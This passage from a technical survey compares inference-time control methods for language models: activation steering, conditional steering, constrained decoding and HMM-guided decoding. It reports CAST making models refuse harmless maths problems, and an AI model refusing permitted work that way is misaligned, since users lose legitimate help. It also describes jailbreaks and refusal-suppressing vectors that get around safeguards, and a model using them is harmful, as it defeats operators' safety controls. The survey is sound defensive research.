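| Best of 500 with a budget | 7.78 | 0.42 | 65.7% | 145 |
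| ARGS guided only by cost | 0.19 | −2.21 | 81.6% | 78 |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.0% | 71 |

Best of 500 with a fixed multiplier of λ = 5 had a lower average cost than InferenceGuard, but almost half of its responses went over budget. Ji and colleagues used fixed multipliers, but a calibrated one would still target the average cost rather than the cost of each response. With Beaver-7B-v3, a model already fine-tuned for safety, InferenceGuard kept 100% of responses within budget, compared with 75.9% for the unguided model, but took 39 seconds per response instead of 1.2.

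The theory also assumes that costs are never negative, but the reported average costs often are. A harmless opening with a negative cost can add to the budget. If the budget is 10, an opening that costs −20 would leave room for a passage that costs 30.

### Errors in the cost model

All four methods limit only what the cost model measures, so even a perfect solution can allow harm that the model misses. Ji and colleagues used the same cost model to guide the search and to evaluate it. Their 91% and 100% therefore show how often responses stayed within the cost model's budget, and the rates of harmless responses may be lower.

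Suppose a frozen model breaks a rule in 10% of its texts and the cost model misses a fifth of the violations. If λ brings the detected rate down to 2%, the true rate is still 4.1%. A per-response limit that removes every detected violation leaves a true rate of 2.2%, and no λ can lower it further. If violating texts also score 1 point higher on helpfulness, the same limit leaves 5.7% at β = 1, because weighting by helpfulness makes the missed violations more likely.

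## Steering a model through its internal activations

Activation steering changes the computation that produces the frozen model's token probabilities, rather than adjusting the probabilities afterwards or choosing among finished texts. While the model writes, an operator adds a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to its internal activations to make the text, for example, briefer or more cautious. Steering vectors are easy to make and switch off, which suits modular objectives, but their effects are hard to confine to the intended behaviour. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three open-weight models toward one behaviour at a time. Depending on the model, the average vector also changed 22 to 33 of the 66 other behaviours they measured.

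### Making a steering vector

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For every token it keeps a list of a few thousand numbers, the activations, and each layer adds its own result to that list before passing it on. Many properties of a text correspond roughly to directions in this space, and the usual recipe finds such a direction by comparing averages:

1. Collect two sets of examples that differ in the property. For a conciseness vector, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, used 540 pairs of prompts, one with a request to be brief and one without.
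2. Run the model on both sets and record the activations at one layer, for instance at the last token before the response.
3. Subtract one average from the other and rescale the difference to length 1. This gives the vector v.
4. During writing, replace the activations h at that layer with h + αv, where the coefficient α sets the strength.

What the two sets have in common cancels out, but any difference besides harmfulness also ends up in v. If the harmful examples are also ruder than the harmless ones, v will partly encode rudeness.

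Operators choose a steering vector's layer and strength by testing. For a refusal vector, *PatchBench* (2026) picks the strength that produces the most refusals on validation prompts without badly damaging the meaning of the responses. Kang and colleagues found that early layers worked best for changing the output language and middle layers for conciseness. A language vector added at the latest layer they tried had almost no effect.

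### Why the coefficient is not a weight

With successor features, a weight is the reward or penalty for a property of the finished text. A steering vector involves no reward and no forecast of how the text will end. The difference is easiest to see if we add the vector just before the model's output layer and ignore the rescaling that models apply there. The output layer scores each token a by the dot product of the activations with that token's own vector, uₐ. Steering adds α(v·uₐ) to the score, so

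new probability of a ∝ π₀(a | s) · exp(α v·uₐ).

Value-guided decoding adds Q(s, a)/β to each token's logit instead of α v·uₐ. Q depends on the text so far, s. Because v·uₐ doesn't, a vector against violence would penalise the word "kill" as much in advice about weeds as in a threat. If the vector is added at an earlier layer, later layers can take context into account, but they still don't estimate how likely the text is to end badly.

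Coefficients also aren't directly comparable across models or behaviours. Kang and colleagues tried strengths from 1 to 8 on Llama models and from 10 to 80 on Qwen models, whose activations are larger. Ong and colleagues scaled their vectors to the size of each layer's activations, but the usable range still varied from ±0.008 for some behaviours on Gemma-3-4B to ±0.8 for others on Qwen2.5-7B. An operator can search for a coefficient that keeps insults below 2% of replies, but has to rerun the steered model for every value. By contrast, LARA's search for a penalty only reweights stored responses.

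### The case for modularity

The argument for treating steering vectors as modular is that operators can make each one separately, from a few hundred examples and with little or no training, and can add several together. When only one vector is in use, setting its coefficient to zero also restores the model's original computation exactly.

To see what this argument assumes, let f(h) measure some behaviour, such as the probability of a refusal, as a function of the activations at one layer. If we add vectors v and u with small strengths a and b, then

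f(h + av + bu) ≈ f(h) + a(g·v) + b(g·u) + ½a²vᵀHv + ½b²uᵀHu + ab·vᵀHu,

where g is the gradient of f (how quickly it changes in each direction) and H is the matrix of its second derivatives (how it curves). The terms in a² and b² mean that the effect isn't proportional to strength. The last term is interference, which appears only when both vectors are active.

If u is meant to control something else, b(g·u) is a side effect, and it remains even when H is zero. Effects can therefore add exactly without being modular. For example, if a politeness vector lowers the refusal rate by 5 points, removing it raises the rate by 5 points, whatever other vectors are active.

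### How far strength can go

Ong and colleagues first found the range of strengths at which each vector left the text fluent, then generated text at five strengths within that range. The effects were close to proportional to the strength. A statistical test rejected a straight line in 12% to 23% of cases, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but the curvature was small. Beyond that range, the text degenerated.

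However, for 15 to 20 of the 67 behaviours in each model, the steering vector failed a basic check that it reliably changes the behaviour it targets. An operator would need another method to add one of these behaviours as an objective.

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how much useful control steering provides. They tried to make two Gemma 2 models work each of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into their answers. A language model gave every answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero.

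| Method | How it works | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | a language model writes an instruction for the concept | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | fine-tunes a small change to the activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA | fine-tunes a small set of extra weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | trains one vector to detect and produce the concept | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference of averages | the recipe above | 0.24 | 0.24 |
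| Sparse autoencoder | uses a direction learned without labels | 0.16 | 0.17 |

These are averages over two layers, with the best strength chosen separately for each concept. Prompting worked much better on the larger model, but the simple vectors did not improve. The simple vectors were still among the best at detecting concepts, ranking a text that contained the concept above one that didn't 94% of the time. So a direction that detects a concept well is not always good for making the model produce it.

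Increasing the strength made every steering method worse at following instructions. In the earlier layers, the concept score itself rose and then fell.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut the result for sparse autoencoders. They used labelled data to choose the directions and tuned the strength of each one, which brought the scores close to LoRA's, though still below prompting's. Neither paper tests safety directly, since mentioning a bridge in every answer is a different task from keeping threats out.

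### Side effects on other behaviours

To measure side effects, Ong and colleagues gave each model 96 prompts, ranging from coding problems to borderline-harmful requests, and had a separate language model score the responses on all 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs they tested showed a significant effect. The median significant effect, over a vector's whole usable range, was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a 1-to-4 scale. On Gemma-3-4B, the largest effect was 1.09 points, when a vector meant to make policy explanations clearer also made the model show more initiative. Random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the activations doesn't by itself explain the effects.

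Some vectors had far fewer side effects than others. On Gemma-3-4B, the vector for initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while the vector for detecting harmful intent changed only 9. That is encouraging for safety vectors, but safety behaviours interacted differently in different model families, so an operator would have to check each model.

In principle, other vectors could cancel a steering vector's side effects. Suppose a politeness vector raises politeness by 1 point and lowers refusals by 0.4, while a refusal vector raises refusals by 1 and lowers politeness by 0.2. Raising refusals by 1 with no change in politeness takes 1.09 units of the refusal vector and 0.22 of the politeness vector. But any change to the objectives means solving for all the coefficients again, and measuring every vector's effect on every behavior took about 128,000 generated responses per model.

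There may also be too few independent effects. About 64% of the variation in the table came from a single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers. By one standard measure, the table had fewer than five effective dimensions, so no choice of coefficients could set dozens of behaviours independently.

Researchers often check for side effects by measuring the angle between two steering vectors, but this angle explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. This is because, in the expansion, the side effect of a steering vector u on a behaviour is g·u, where g describes how the model responds, and g may point in a different direction from that behaviour's own steering vector. The angle is also the same in either order, so it can't capture side effects that depend on which vector is applied. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty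 more often, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

Ong and colleagues' forecast approximates g·u from ordinary, unsteered text. For the largest predicted effects, it got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. An operator could use the forecast to choose which behaviours to test, but it is too unreliable to replace the tests. All the scores also depend on an automated judge. When one of the researchers rated 15 important behaviours blind, the ratings matched the judge's closely enough to meet the researchers' standard on only four.

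### Adding two vectors

Ong and colleagues steered one behaviour at a time, so their results don't show whether two vectors keep their effects when combined. Kang and colleagues tested this on four Llama and Qwen models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They used vectors for output language, for conciseness and for suppressing refusals, which they studied as a failure mode. Earlier attempts to sum several vectors at one layer had mostly failed, so Kang and colleagues added each vector at the layer where it worked best alone.

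They combined the scores for each attribute and for relevance into one harmonic mean, then compared steering with written instructions:

- Language plus refusal suppression beat prompting on all four models.
- Language plus conciseness generally did worse than prompting and varied more between languages.
- All three together beat prompting, but with even more variation.

Prompting was a weak baseline in the first and third tests, because the models often refused when asked to answer without restrictions. The comparison shows that the effects can coexist, but it doesn't show that each is as strong as it would be alone. The results also imply a safety risk, because a vector that weakens refusals can keep working alongside one added for an unrelated purpose.

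Kang and colleagues suggest, based on three pairings, that vectors combine well when they are nearly orthogonal. But most pairs of directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B's activations, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.016. Orthogonal vectors can also interfere, because vᵀHu can be large even when v·u is zero.

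### Whether refusals survive

Refusals are especially important because many operators rely on a model's existing safety training while steering other behavior. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered three models toward corrigibility (accepting human correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. They then sent harmful requests, both plainly and with six kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around refusals). The table gives the percentage of requests that produced unsafe responses.

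| Model | Unsteered | Steered | Steered, refusal direction removed from the vector | Steered, learned direction removed from the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5 | 35.0 | 33.6 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5 | 12.5 | 10.8 | 2.3 |

Even steering Llama toward corrigibility, a safety goal, did damage, raising the rate by 18 points. A test that used only plain harmful requests could easily miss the problem, since steering raised the rate for those by only 0.6 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.4 points on Qwen2.5-14B. On Llama, steering away from these behaviours also weakened refusals against some attacks. If the effect were proportional to the steering, reversing the direction would have strengthened those refusals.

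*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) links such damage to overlap between the steering vector and the model's refusal direction, the direction that most directly controls refusals. But Li and Kasneci found that removing the refusal direction from the vector helped only a little, and Ong and colleagues found that a vector's overlap with the refusal direction didn't predict its effect on refusals.

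Li and Kasneci instead learn which direction r to remove, replacing v with v − (r·v)r and rescaling it to its original length. They choose r to restore refusals of harmful requests, using Lagrange multipliers to limit false refusals and changes to the intended effect. The repaired vectors kept 88% to 113% of the original effect on average. In a test on Llama, dropping both limits raised false refusals by 50 points. The repair works well, but it adds an optimisation with three sets of prompts to a method that was appealing because it needed almost no training. In the main experiments, Li and Kasneci also repair one vector at a time, so those experiments don't show whether a sum of repaired vectors is safe.

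### Steering only when a condition holds

One way to limit side effects is to leave most prompts alone. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) introduced a method called CAST, which adds a second vector, c, to recognise the prompts that need steering. (Li and Kasneci use the same abbreviation for their unrelated repair method.) In its simplest form, the rule is

h′ = h + αv if cos(h, c) > θ, and h′ = h otherwise,

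where the operator may check the condition at a different layer from the one that receives v. As *C-ΔΘ* (2026) describes, the check takes place only while the model reads the prompt. A search over layers, thresholds θ and directions of comparison finds the setting that best separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Operators can add a condition for each forbidden topic, or reverse the comparison so that the model refuses everything except one topic.

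Conditional activation steering (CAST) applies a steering vector only when a prompt meets a condition. This is more modular than steering on every prompt, because an inactive vector can't have side effects, but it depends on the condition separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. *AlphaSteer* (2025) reports that CAST scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems with every model tested. On Llama-3.1-8B, the problems fell on the same side of the threshold as harmful prompts, so the model refused to solve them.

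Much smaller errors also accumulate. Suppose 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones trigger a condition. If 1% of prompts are harmful, 84% of the prompts that trigger it are harmless. With seven such conditions and independent errors, 30% of harmless prompts would trigger at least one.

Steering can trigger correctly and still produce a bad response. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that three kinds of jailbreak had a 100% attack success rate against CAST, because the added vector reduced the text to repetition and the automated judge counted this as compliance. The attacks didn't yield usable harmful content, but the model didn't produce proper refusals.

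*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) reports that CAST's on/off trigger often didn't fire, so CAST reduced toxicity only slightly, especially on Gemma 2 2B. The paper's own method varies the steering strength with the input. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) summarises two other methods that adapt to the text. Angular steering rotates the activations only if they already point toward the target, and SADI amplifies selected activations in proportion to their size.

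CAST also can't catch a harmless prompt that leads to a harmful answer, because its check runs before the model writes anything. A value function, by contrast, can lower the probability of a token halfway through a reply. With CAST, each objective needs a second vector, a threshold and another layer setting, and an operator must tune them all again for a new model.

### Nonlinear steering

Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, address interference by dropping the assumption that attributes have fixed directions. Their method, K-Steering, trains one small neural network to recognise all the attributes from the model's activations. To steer, it computes

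L = −(average score of the wanted attributes) + (average score of the unwanted ones)

and moves the activations a step in the direction that lowers L fastest. That direction depends on the current activations and on which attributes the operator has selected, so the method can take interactions into account. L is an explicit objective, which ordinary steering lacks, but it scores the current activations and doesn't predict the finished text.

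K-Steering was tested on six conversational tones and ten debating styles, against a baseline that averaged the vectors for the chosen attributes. The table shows how much each method raised the probability of the chosen tones, as measured by a separate classifier applied to the model's final layer.

| Tones at once | Method | OLMo-2-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Averaged vectors | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
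| 1 | K-Steering | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| 2 | Averaged vectors | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | K-Steering | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 3 | Averaged vectors | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 3 | K-Steering | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

K-Steering beat averaged vectors in all but one setting, although Oozeer and colleagues write that it won or tied in all. Its advantage was largest for a single attribute on two of the three models, and both methods had little effect with three tones. The researchers also chose the 15 cases where the classifier measured the largest differences and had a language model judge the text itself, which agreed with the classifier in only 10. With three attributes, the judge preferred averaged vectors in three of five cases. When the researchers steered every layer instead of one, neither method was clearly better.

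On 171 multiple-choice questions testing general knowledge, K-Steering's scores matched the unsteered model's to three decimal places in all six settings, while averaged vectors lowered Llama's scores by 2 to 5 points. Such exact agreement suggests that K-Steering hardly affected multiple-choice answers, so longer tasks would be a better test.

Operators can choose any combination of K-Steering's learned attributes without retraining. But Oozeer and colleagues calibrated the steering strength separately for every combination, and ten styles have 175 combinations of up to three. Adding an eleventh style would require labelled examples and a retrained network, which could also change how the model responds to the other ten.

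## Constrained decoding

Unlike activation steering, which can only make a behaviour rarer, constrained decoding can rule out every text that breaks a formally stated rule. It does this by removing the offending tokens from the options at each step. The guarantee covers only what the rule states, so its value for safety depends on how much of an objective an operator can write as a formal rule.

### Masking tokens

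The simplest kind of formal rule is a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and instructions for moving between them as a text grows. Suppose an operator wants to block phone numbers and defines a phone number as seven digits, with or without hyphens or spaces between them. The automaton needs eight states, seven for counts of zero to six digits and one for a violation. Each digit raises the count, a hyphen or space leaves it unchanged, and anything else resets it to zero. At every step, in a process called masking, the decoder gives zero probability to each token that would bring the count to seven and rescales the other probabilities.

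Rules about nested structures, such as matching brackets in a program, need a context-free grammar, which a finite automaton can't fully replace. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes the same procedure for grammars, in which a parser masks every token that provably leads outside the grammar. It gives the example of restricting a program to a specific set of function names. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports that masked decoding runs nearly as fast as unconstrained decoding, after some preprocessing for each grammar and vocabulary.

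Automata are easy to combine. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024) lists standard operations including intersection (both rules must hold), union (at least one must hold) and complement (the rule must not hold). To add a rule, an operator intersects its automaton with the existing one. To remove it, the operator rebuilds the intersection without it. Neither change requires training, and the output still never breaks the current rules.

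An automaton that combines two rules has to track every pair of their states, so an eight-state rule and a ten-state rule can produce 80 states. Rules can also contradict each other. If one rule requires an office's phone number and another forbids all phone numbers, no text satisfies both. Operators also can't reweight a hard rule, because it is either on or off.

### How masking distorts the text

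Masking checks only whether an acceptable ending is possible, not how likely it is. Suppose someone asks how to reach a colleague, and the frozen model starts its answer with "Call" 80% of the time and "Email" 20% of the time. Only 5% of the answers that start with "Call" avoid a phone number, for example by suggesting a visit to the office, while all of the answers that start with "Email" avoid one.

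| First token | Frozen model | Acceptable endings | Masking | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call | 80% | 5% | 80% | 16.7% |
| Email | 20% | 100% | 20% | 83.3% |

The last column shows what would happen if we let the frozen model write complete answers and discarded those with a phone number. Acceptable answers that begin with "Call" make up 4% of all answers (80% × 5%) and those that begin with "Email" make up 20%, so "Call" should have a probability of 4/24. Masking leaves it at 80%, because neither token breaks the rule yet. The model then often writes "Call me on 555-013" before the mask blocks the last digit. The answer obeys the rule, but it reads badly and reveals six of the seven digits.

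*Grammar-Aligned Decoding* (Park, Wang et al., 2024) demonstrated the effect with Mixtral-8x7B. When asked for a binary string ending in 1, the model produced one about 90% of the time. When masking enforced a grammar that allowed only 00000 and five-digit strings starting with 1, only 30% of the strings ended in 1, because whenever the model started with 0 it could only continue to 00000. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu et al., 2026) calculates the distortion for a model that gives all binary strings equal probability. The grammar allows 17 strings, so 00000 should have a probability of 1/17, but masking gives it 1/2.

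*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the analysis to speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a fast method draft tokens and the main model check them.

### The correct weighting

Let h(s) be the probability that the frozen model, left to itself, finishes the partial text s acceptably, and h(s, a) the same probability after the next token a. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives the correct next-token probability from Bayes' rule:

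π₀(a | s) · h(s, a) / h(s).

Masking replaces h(s, a) with 1 whenever it is above zero.

The correct rule is the tilted distribution with an infinite penalty. If a violation follows a token with probability p and has penalty c, the soft value multiplies that token's probability by 1 − p + p · exp(−c/β). As c grows, the last term goes to zero, leaving 1 − p, which is h(s, a). β no longer matters because an infinite penalty for violations outweighs any finite penalty for departing from the frozen model.

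SF-Gen also computes the probability of an acceptable ending, as 1 + Q, but uses it as a cap instead of a multiplier. In the example, this would lower "Call" to 5%, below the correct 16.7%.

The difficulty is computing h, which is a sum over all possible continuations. The corrections below estimate it in different ways.

### Learning from earlier samples

Park and colleagues' method, ASAp (adaptive sampling with approximate expected futures), starts with masking and improves as it generates more texts. After each text, it records how much of the frozen model's probability the grammar blocked at each step, and uses these records to lower its estimates of h for every partial text it has visited. The estimates never fall below the true values of h, and Park and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to those values.

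In practice, ASAp can converge very slowly. Park and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on 36 problems and drew 2,000 samples for each. ASAp brought the average probability of the sampled texts closer to its target than masking did on two types of programming problem, but not on sentence parsing. On one problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct programs and masking produced 12. On another, where ASAp converged slowly, it produced 69 and masking produced 363. ASAp also starts afresh for every prompt, so it is better suited to generating thousands of answers to one question than to running a chatbot that answers each question once.

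According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), masking and ASAp differ only in how far they go back after an error. Masking goes back one token and ASAp returns to the beginning. The paper's method usually goes back to a recent point where the next token was uncertain, which trades some accuracy for speed.

Özgü and colleagues instead train a small predictor called SHIM before decoding begins. The frozen model writes 1,000 texts without constraints, and the predictor learns whether a text will end up grammatical from the parser's current state and the next token. During decoding, SHIM multiplies the probability of each allowed token by this prediction. *The Parser Already Knows* reports results on 14 grammars for a programming task:

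| Method | Average KL divergence from the correct distribution | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, limited to 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM (logistic regression) | 0.038 | 2.52 |

SHIM was closer than masking to the correct distribution on 12 of the 14 grammars. It may have been faster because it avoided the long detours that masking can cause. The evidence from database queries is thinner because there were only four, and masking was best on one of them. The main drawback for modularity is that each new grammar needs its own predictor. Training takes at most five minutes once the samples exist, but for a safety rule that is rarely broken, 1,000 texts would contain few violations to train on.

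### Sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo needs no training. Lew, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, proposed it for language models. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, developed it further. The system writes several texts in parallel and repeats three steps:

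1. **Extend.** Add a token to each text, with masking.
2. **Reweight.** Multiply each text's weight by the share of the frozen model's probability that the mask allowed. Then apply any further checks.
3. **Resample.** Draw a new set of texts in proportion to the weights, so that promising ones are copied and poor ones dropped.

With ten texts in the phone example, about eight start with "Call" and two with "Email". Masking eventually reduces the average weight of the "Call" texts to 0.05, so their total is 8 × 0.05 = 0.4, while the "Email" texts keep a total of 2. "Call" therefore gets 0.4/2.4, the correct 16.7%. But this holds only on average. There is an 11% chance that all ten texts start with "Call", and resampling can't produce an opening that no text has.

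The further checks can be any non-negative scores, called potentials. The target distribution is the frozen model's probability multiplied by all the potentials. If each potential is exp(r/β) for some reward r, this is the tilted distribution for the sum of the rewards. An operator could therefore use a safety classifier as a potential and add, remove or reweight it without retraining the model.

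Loula and colleagues tested generating ten texts in parallel on four tasks. The potentials checked the output's meaning, for example by running partial programs on test cases. The molecule column gives an average drug-likeness score, and the other columns give accuracy.

| Method | Planning goals | Molecules | Data science code | Database queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.063 | 0.132 | 0.213 | 0.531 |
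| Masking | 0.086 | 0.189 | – | 0.559 |
| Masking, reweighted at the end | 0.083 | 0.228 | – | 0.597 |
| Full sequential Monte Carlo | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.407 | 0.620 |

Correcting the distortion helped a little on two tasks and not at all on planning goals. Most of the improvement came from the potentials and resampling, and Loula and colleagues suggest that masking may distort the output less on these tasks than in ordinary prose. None of the tasks involved safety. The checks rarely added more than about 30 milliseconds per token, but the system also has to generate ten texts to return one.

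### Ctrl-G

Zhang and colleagues' method, Ctrl-G, trains a hidden Markov model (HMM) once to approximate the frozen model, and accepts new rules afterwards. An HMM is a much simpler model that is always in one of a fixed number of hidden states, each with its own probabilities for the next token and the next state. Given the current state, the HMM's predictions don't depend on the earlier text.

This makes it possible to add up the probabilities of all acceptable endings. Let a_t(z, q) be the probability that a text ends acceptably if, after t tokens, the HMM is in state z and the automaton is in state q. Working backwards from the maximum length,

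a_t(z, q) = Σ_z′ P(z′ | z) · Σ_x P(x | z′) · a_{t+1}(z′, q_x),

where x is the next token and q_x is the automaton's state after it. At the last token, a is 1 if the automaton is in an accepting state and 0 otherwise. Averaging a over the HMM's likely current states gives an estimate of h for each possible next token. Ctrl-G then multiplies the frozen model's probabilities by these estimates.

A new rule only requires a new automaton and another backward calculation. The output satisfies the rule even if the HMM is a poor approximation, because a token that leaves no acceptable ending gets a weight of exactly zero. Errors in the HMM affect only how natural the text is. Zhang and colleagues show the benefit of looking ahead by requiring a sentence to end with "in the park". Masking attached the phrase to an unrelated, garbled sentence, while Ctrl-G produced "A man and a woman are walking in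 the park".

The main experiment used TULU2-7B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it for story writing, drew 5 million samples from it and used them to train an HMM with 32,768 hidden states and about 2 billion parameters. The models then had to continue a story or fill a gap in one, using given phrases and staying within a word limit. People rated the quality of the writing from 1 to 5 without knowing these requirements.

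| Model | Continuation: rules met | Quality | Gap: rules met | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TULU2-7B, prompted | 1% | 3.88 | 3% | 2.74 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 59% | 4.26 | 27% | 3.10 |
| TULU2-7B with Ctrl-G | 100% | 3.96 | 100% | 3.59 |

GPT-4 is now an old model, so prompting a newer one would probably work better, but it still wouldn't guarantee compliance. Ctrl-G's time per token grows in proportion to the size of the automaton, which matters when combining rules multiplies the number of states. *The Parser Already Knows* notes that Ctrl-G also can't directly handle general grammars, such as the one for database queries. *Tractable Hierarchical Control of Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to automata with a stack, which can track nested structures.

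Zhang and colleagues mention detoxification with a list of banned words, but only as future work.

### TRACE

Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, use an HMM for properties that have no formal definition. Their method, TRACE, replaces the automaton with a small classifier that gives every token x in the vocabulary a weight w(x) between 0 and 1. The estimated probability that a text is, for example, non-toxic is the product of its tokens' weights. This simple form allows a backward calculation like Ctrl-G's:

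b_t(z) = Σ_z′ P(z′ | z) · b_{t+1}(z′) · Σ_x P(x | z′) · w(x),

where b_t(z) is the expected product of the weights of all later tokens.

If the reward r is β times the sum of the logs of the weights, the product of the weights equals exp(r/β). TRACE therefore computes the soft value exactly for the HMM and this reward. Doubling the penalty requires squaring every weight and repeating the backward calculation.

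Setting up TRACE for GPT-2 large on one graphics processor took about 18 hours to draw 10 million samples and 2 hours to train an HMM with 4,096 hidden states. Fitting the weights for a new property then took about 10 seconds or less, and decoding took about 1.1 times as long as without TRACE.

For detoxification, Weng and colleagues used openings from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations of each. They compared TRACE with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes the model on pairs of better and worse texts. Diversity is the share of three-word sequences that are distinct.

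| Model | Method | Maximum toxicity | Openings with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Unguided | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.57 | 0.86 |
| GPT-2 large | DPO | 0.180 | 2.6% | 21.59 | 0.78 |
| GPT-2 large | TRACE | 0.187 | 2.6% | 27.51 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2B | Unguided | 0.359 | 23% | 15.75 | 0.85 |
| Gemma 2B | DPO | 0.222 | 6% | 14.39 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2B | TRACE | 0.189 | 2% | 17.68 | 0.85 |

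TRACE matched or beat fine-tuning and produced more varied text. Weng and colleagues also report large gains over older decoding methods, but they copied most of the older methods' scores from earlier papers. In the copied scores, DAPT and PPLM appear more toxic than unguided GPT-2, which suggests that the earlier papers used a different version of Perspective API. As with SF-Gen, the same classifier supplied the training labels and scored the results.

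The token weights are a crude approximation. For toxicity, their cross-entropy (a measure of prediction error) was 0.386, compared with 0.007 for a neural classifier. Word order does not affect the score, so "add the acid to the water" and "add the water to the acid" score the same, although only the second is dangerous. Weng and colleagues also sharpened the labels before fitting the weights, so that a text with a 30% chance of being non-toxic counted as having a 0.4% chance. This makes TRACE stricter than the original classifier.

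### Combining properties in TRACE

TRACE provides unusually direct evidence on modularity. Weng and colleagues steered GPT-2 large toward non-toxic text, political text or both:

| Objectives in force | Maximum toxicity | Political content |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.386 | 0.169 |
| Non-toxic | 0.186 | 0.168 |
| Political | 0.379 | 0.333 |
| Both | 0.190 | 0.344 |

Adding or removing either objective hardly changed the other score. This is much closer to the definition of modular than SF-Gen's results, in which removing one objective weakened two others. However, the test covered only two objectives, and Weng and colleagues found no significant negative correlation between them in the data. Two related safety objectives, such as threats and insults, would be a harder test.

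The TRACE paper describes two ways to combine objectives. Multiplying the two sets of token weights and running one backward calculation accounts for faults that occur together, while multiplying two separate forecasts does not. In the worked example, token A has a 90% chance of no toxicity and a 90% chance of no leak. Separate forecasts give an 81% chance of avoiding both, but the correct figure is 90% because the faults always coincide. The experiments seem to use separate forecasts, since one variant adjusts only the political one.

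### What an HMM stores compared with ψ

ψ stores only the averages of chosen features, while an HMM stores an approximate distribution over whole continuations. Like ψ, an HMM becomes out of date if the frozen model changes.

| Component | A new objective requires | It can express |
|---|---|---|
| ψ | new weights, if the features contain the information | weighted sums of the features |
| HMM with an automaton | a new automaton | any rule the automaton can state, including counts and combinations |
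| HMM with token weights | a few seconds of fitting | penalties that depend on which tokens occur |

An automaton can therefore enforce the limit of two personal details, or forbid an insult only when an address also appears, if it can recognise insults and addresses. With ψ, each rule would need its own feature.

The drawback is that the HMM represents the context much more crudely than a network that predicts ψ, which can use the whole text so far. The HMM carries information forward from earlier text only through its current hidden state, which holds at most 12 bits on average with 4,096 states and 15 bits with 32,768. Özgü and colleagues also argue that approximating a language model's full distribution is difficult and introduces significant errors. More data reduces these errors only slowly. On Gemma 2B, raising the number of training samples from 1 million to 10 million lowered TRACE's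 toxicity score from 0.195 to 0.189.

### Phone numbers and bomb-making advice

"No phone numbers" is close to a formal rule, but the automaton still misclassifies some text. It blocks the date range "2019-2020", which has eight digits, and allows "five five five, oh one three four". An operator can extend the rule to cover spelled-out digits and exempt public helplines. A rule against *private* numbers is harder, because the digits don't show whose number it is.

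"No bomb-making advice" is a rule about meaning. An automaton can still express it in principle, since Zhang and colleagues point out that automata can represent any logical constraint on texts of limited length. But if the forbidden texts share no simple pattern, the automaton might have to list them one by one, and someone would first have to decide which texts to forbid.

A list of banned words is more practical but only loosely related to the harm. Even with the correct weighting, dangerous replies that contain no banned word get through, as do violations that a cost model misses. The list also blocks some harmless replies, such as news reports and history lessons. Masking could do worse, because the model may replace a banned word with a synonym and continue the dangerous instructions.

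Neither TRACE nor sequential Monte Carlo extends the automaton's guarantee to the meaning of a text. TRACE can learn a semantic property from examples, but it only makes violations less likely, and its token weights would be poor at distinguishing instructions from a discussion of the same subject. Sequential Monte Carlo can use a better classifier, but the result is only as reliable as that classifier.

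### Rules for tool calls

Formal rules fit agents' tool calls better than they fit prose, because a call has a fixed format with a tool name and arguments. Many safety rules for agents also concern the order of actions. For example, a bank might require an identity check before any transfer. An automaton can enforce this with one state for "not yet checked" and another for "checked".

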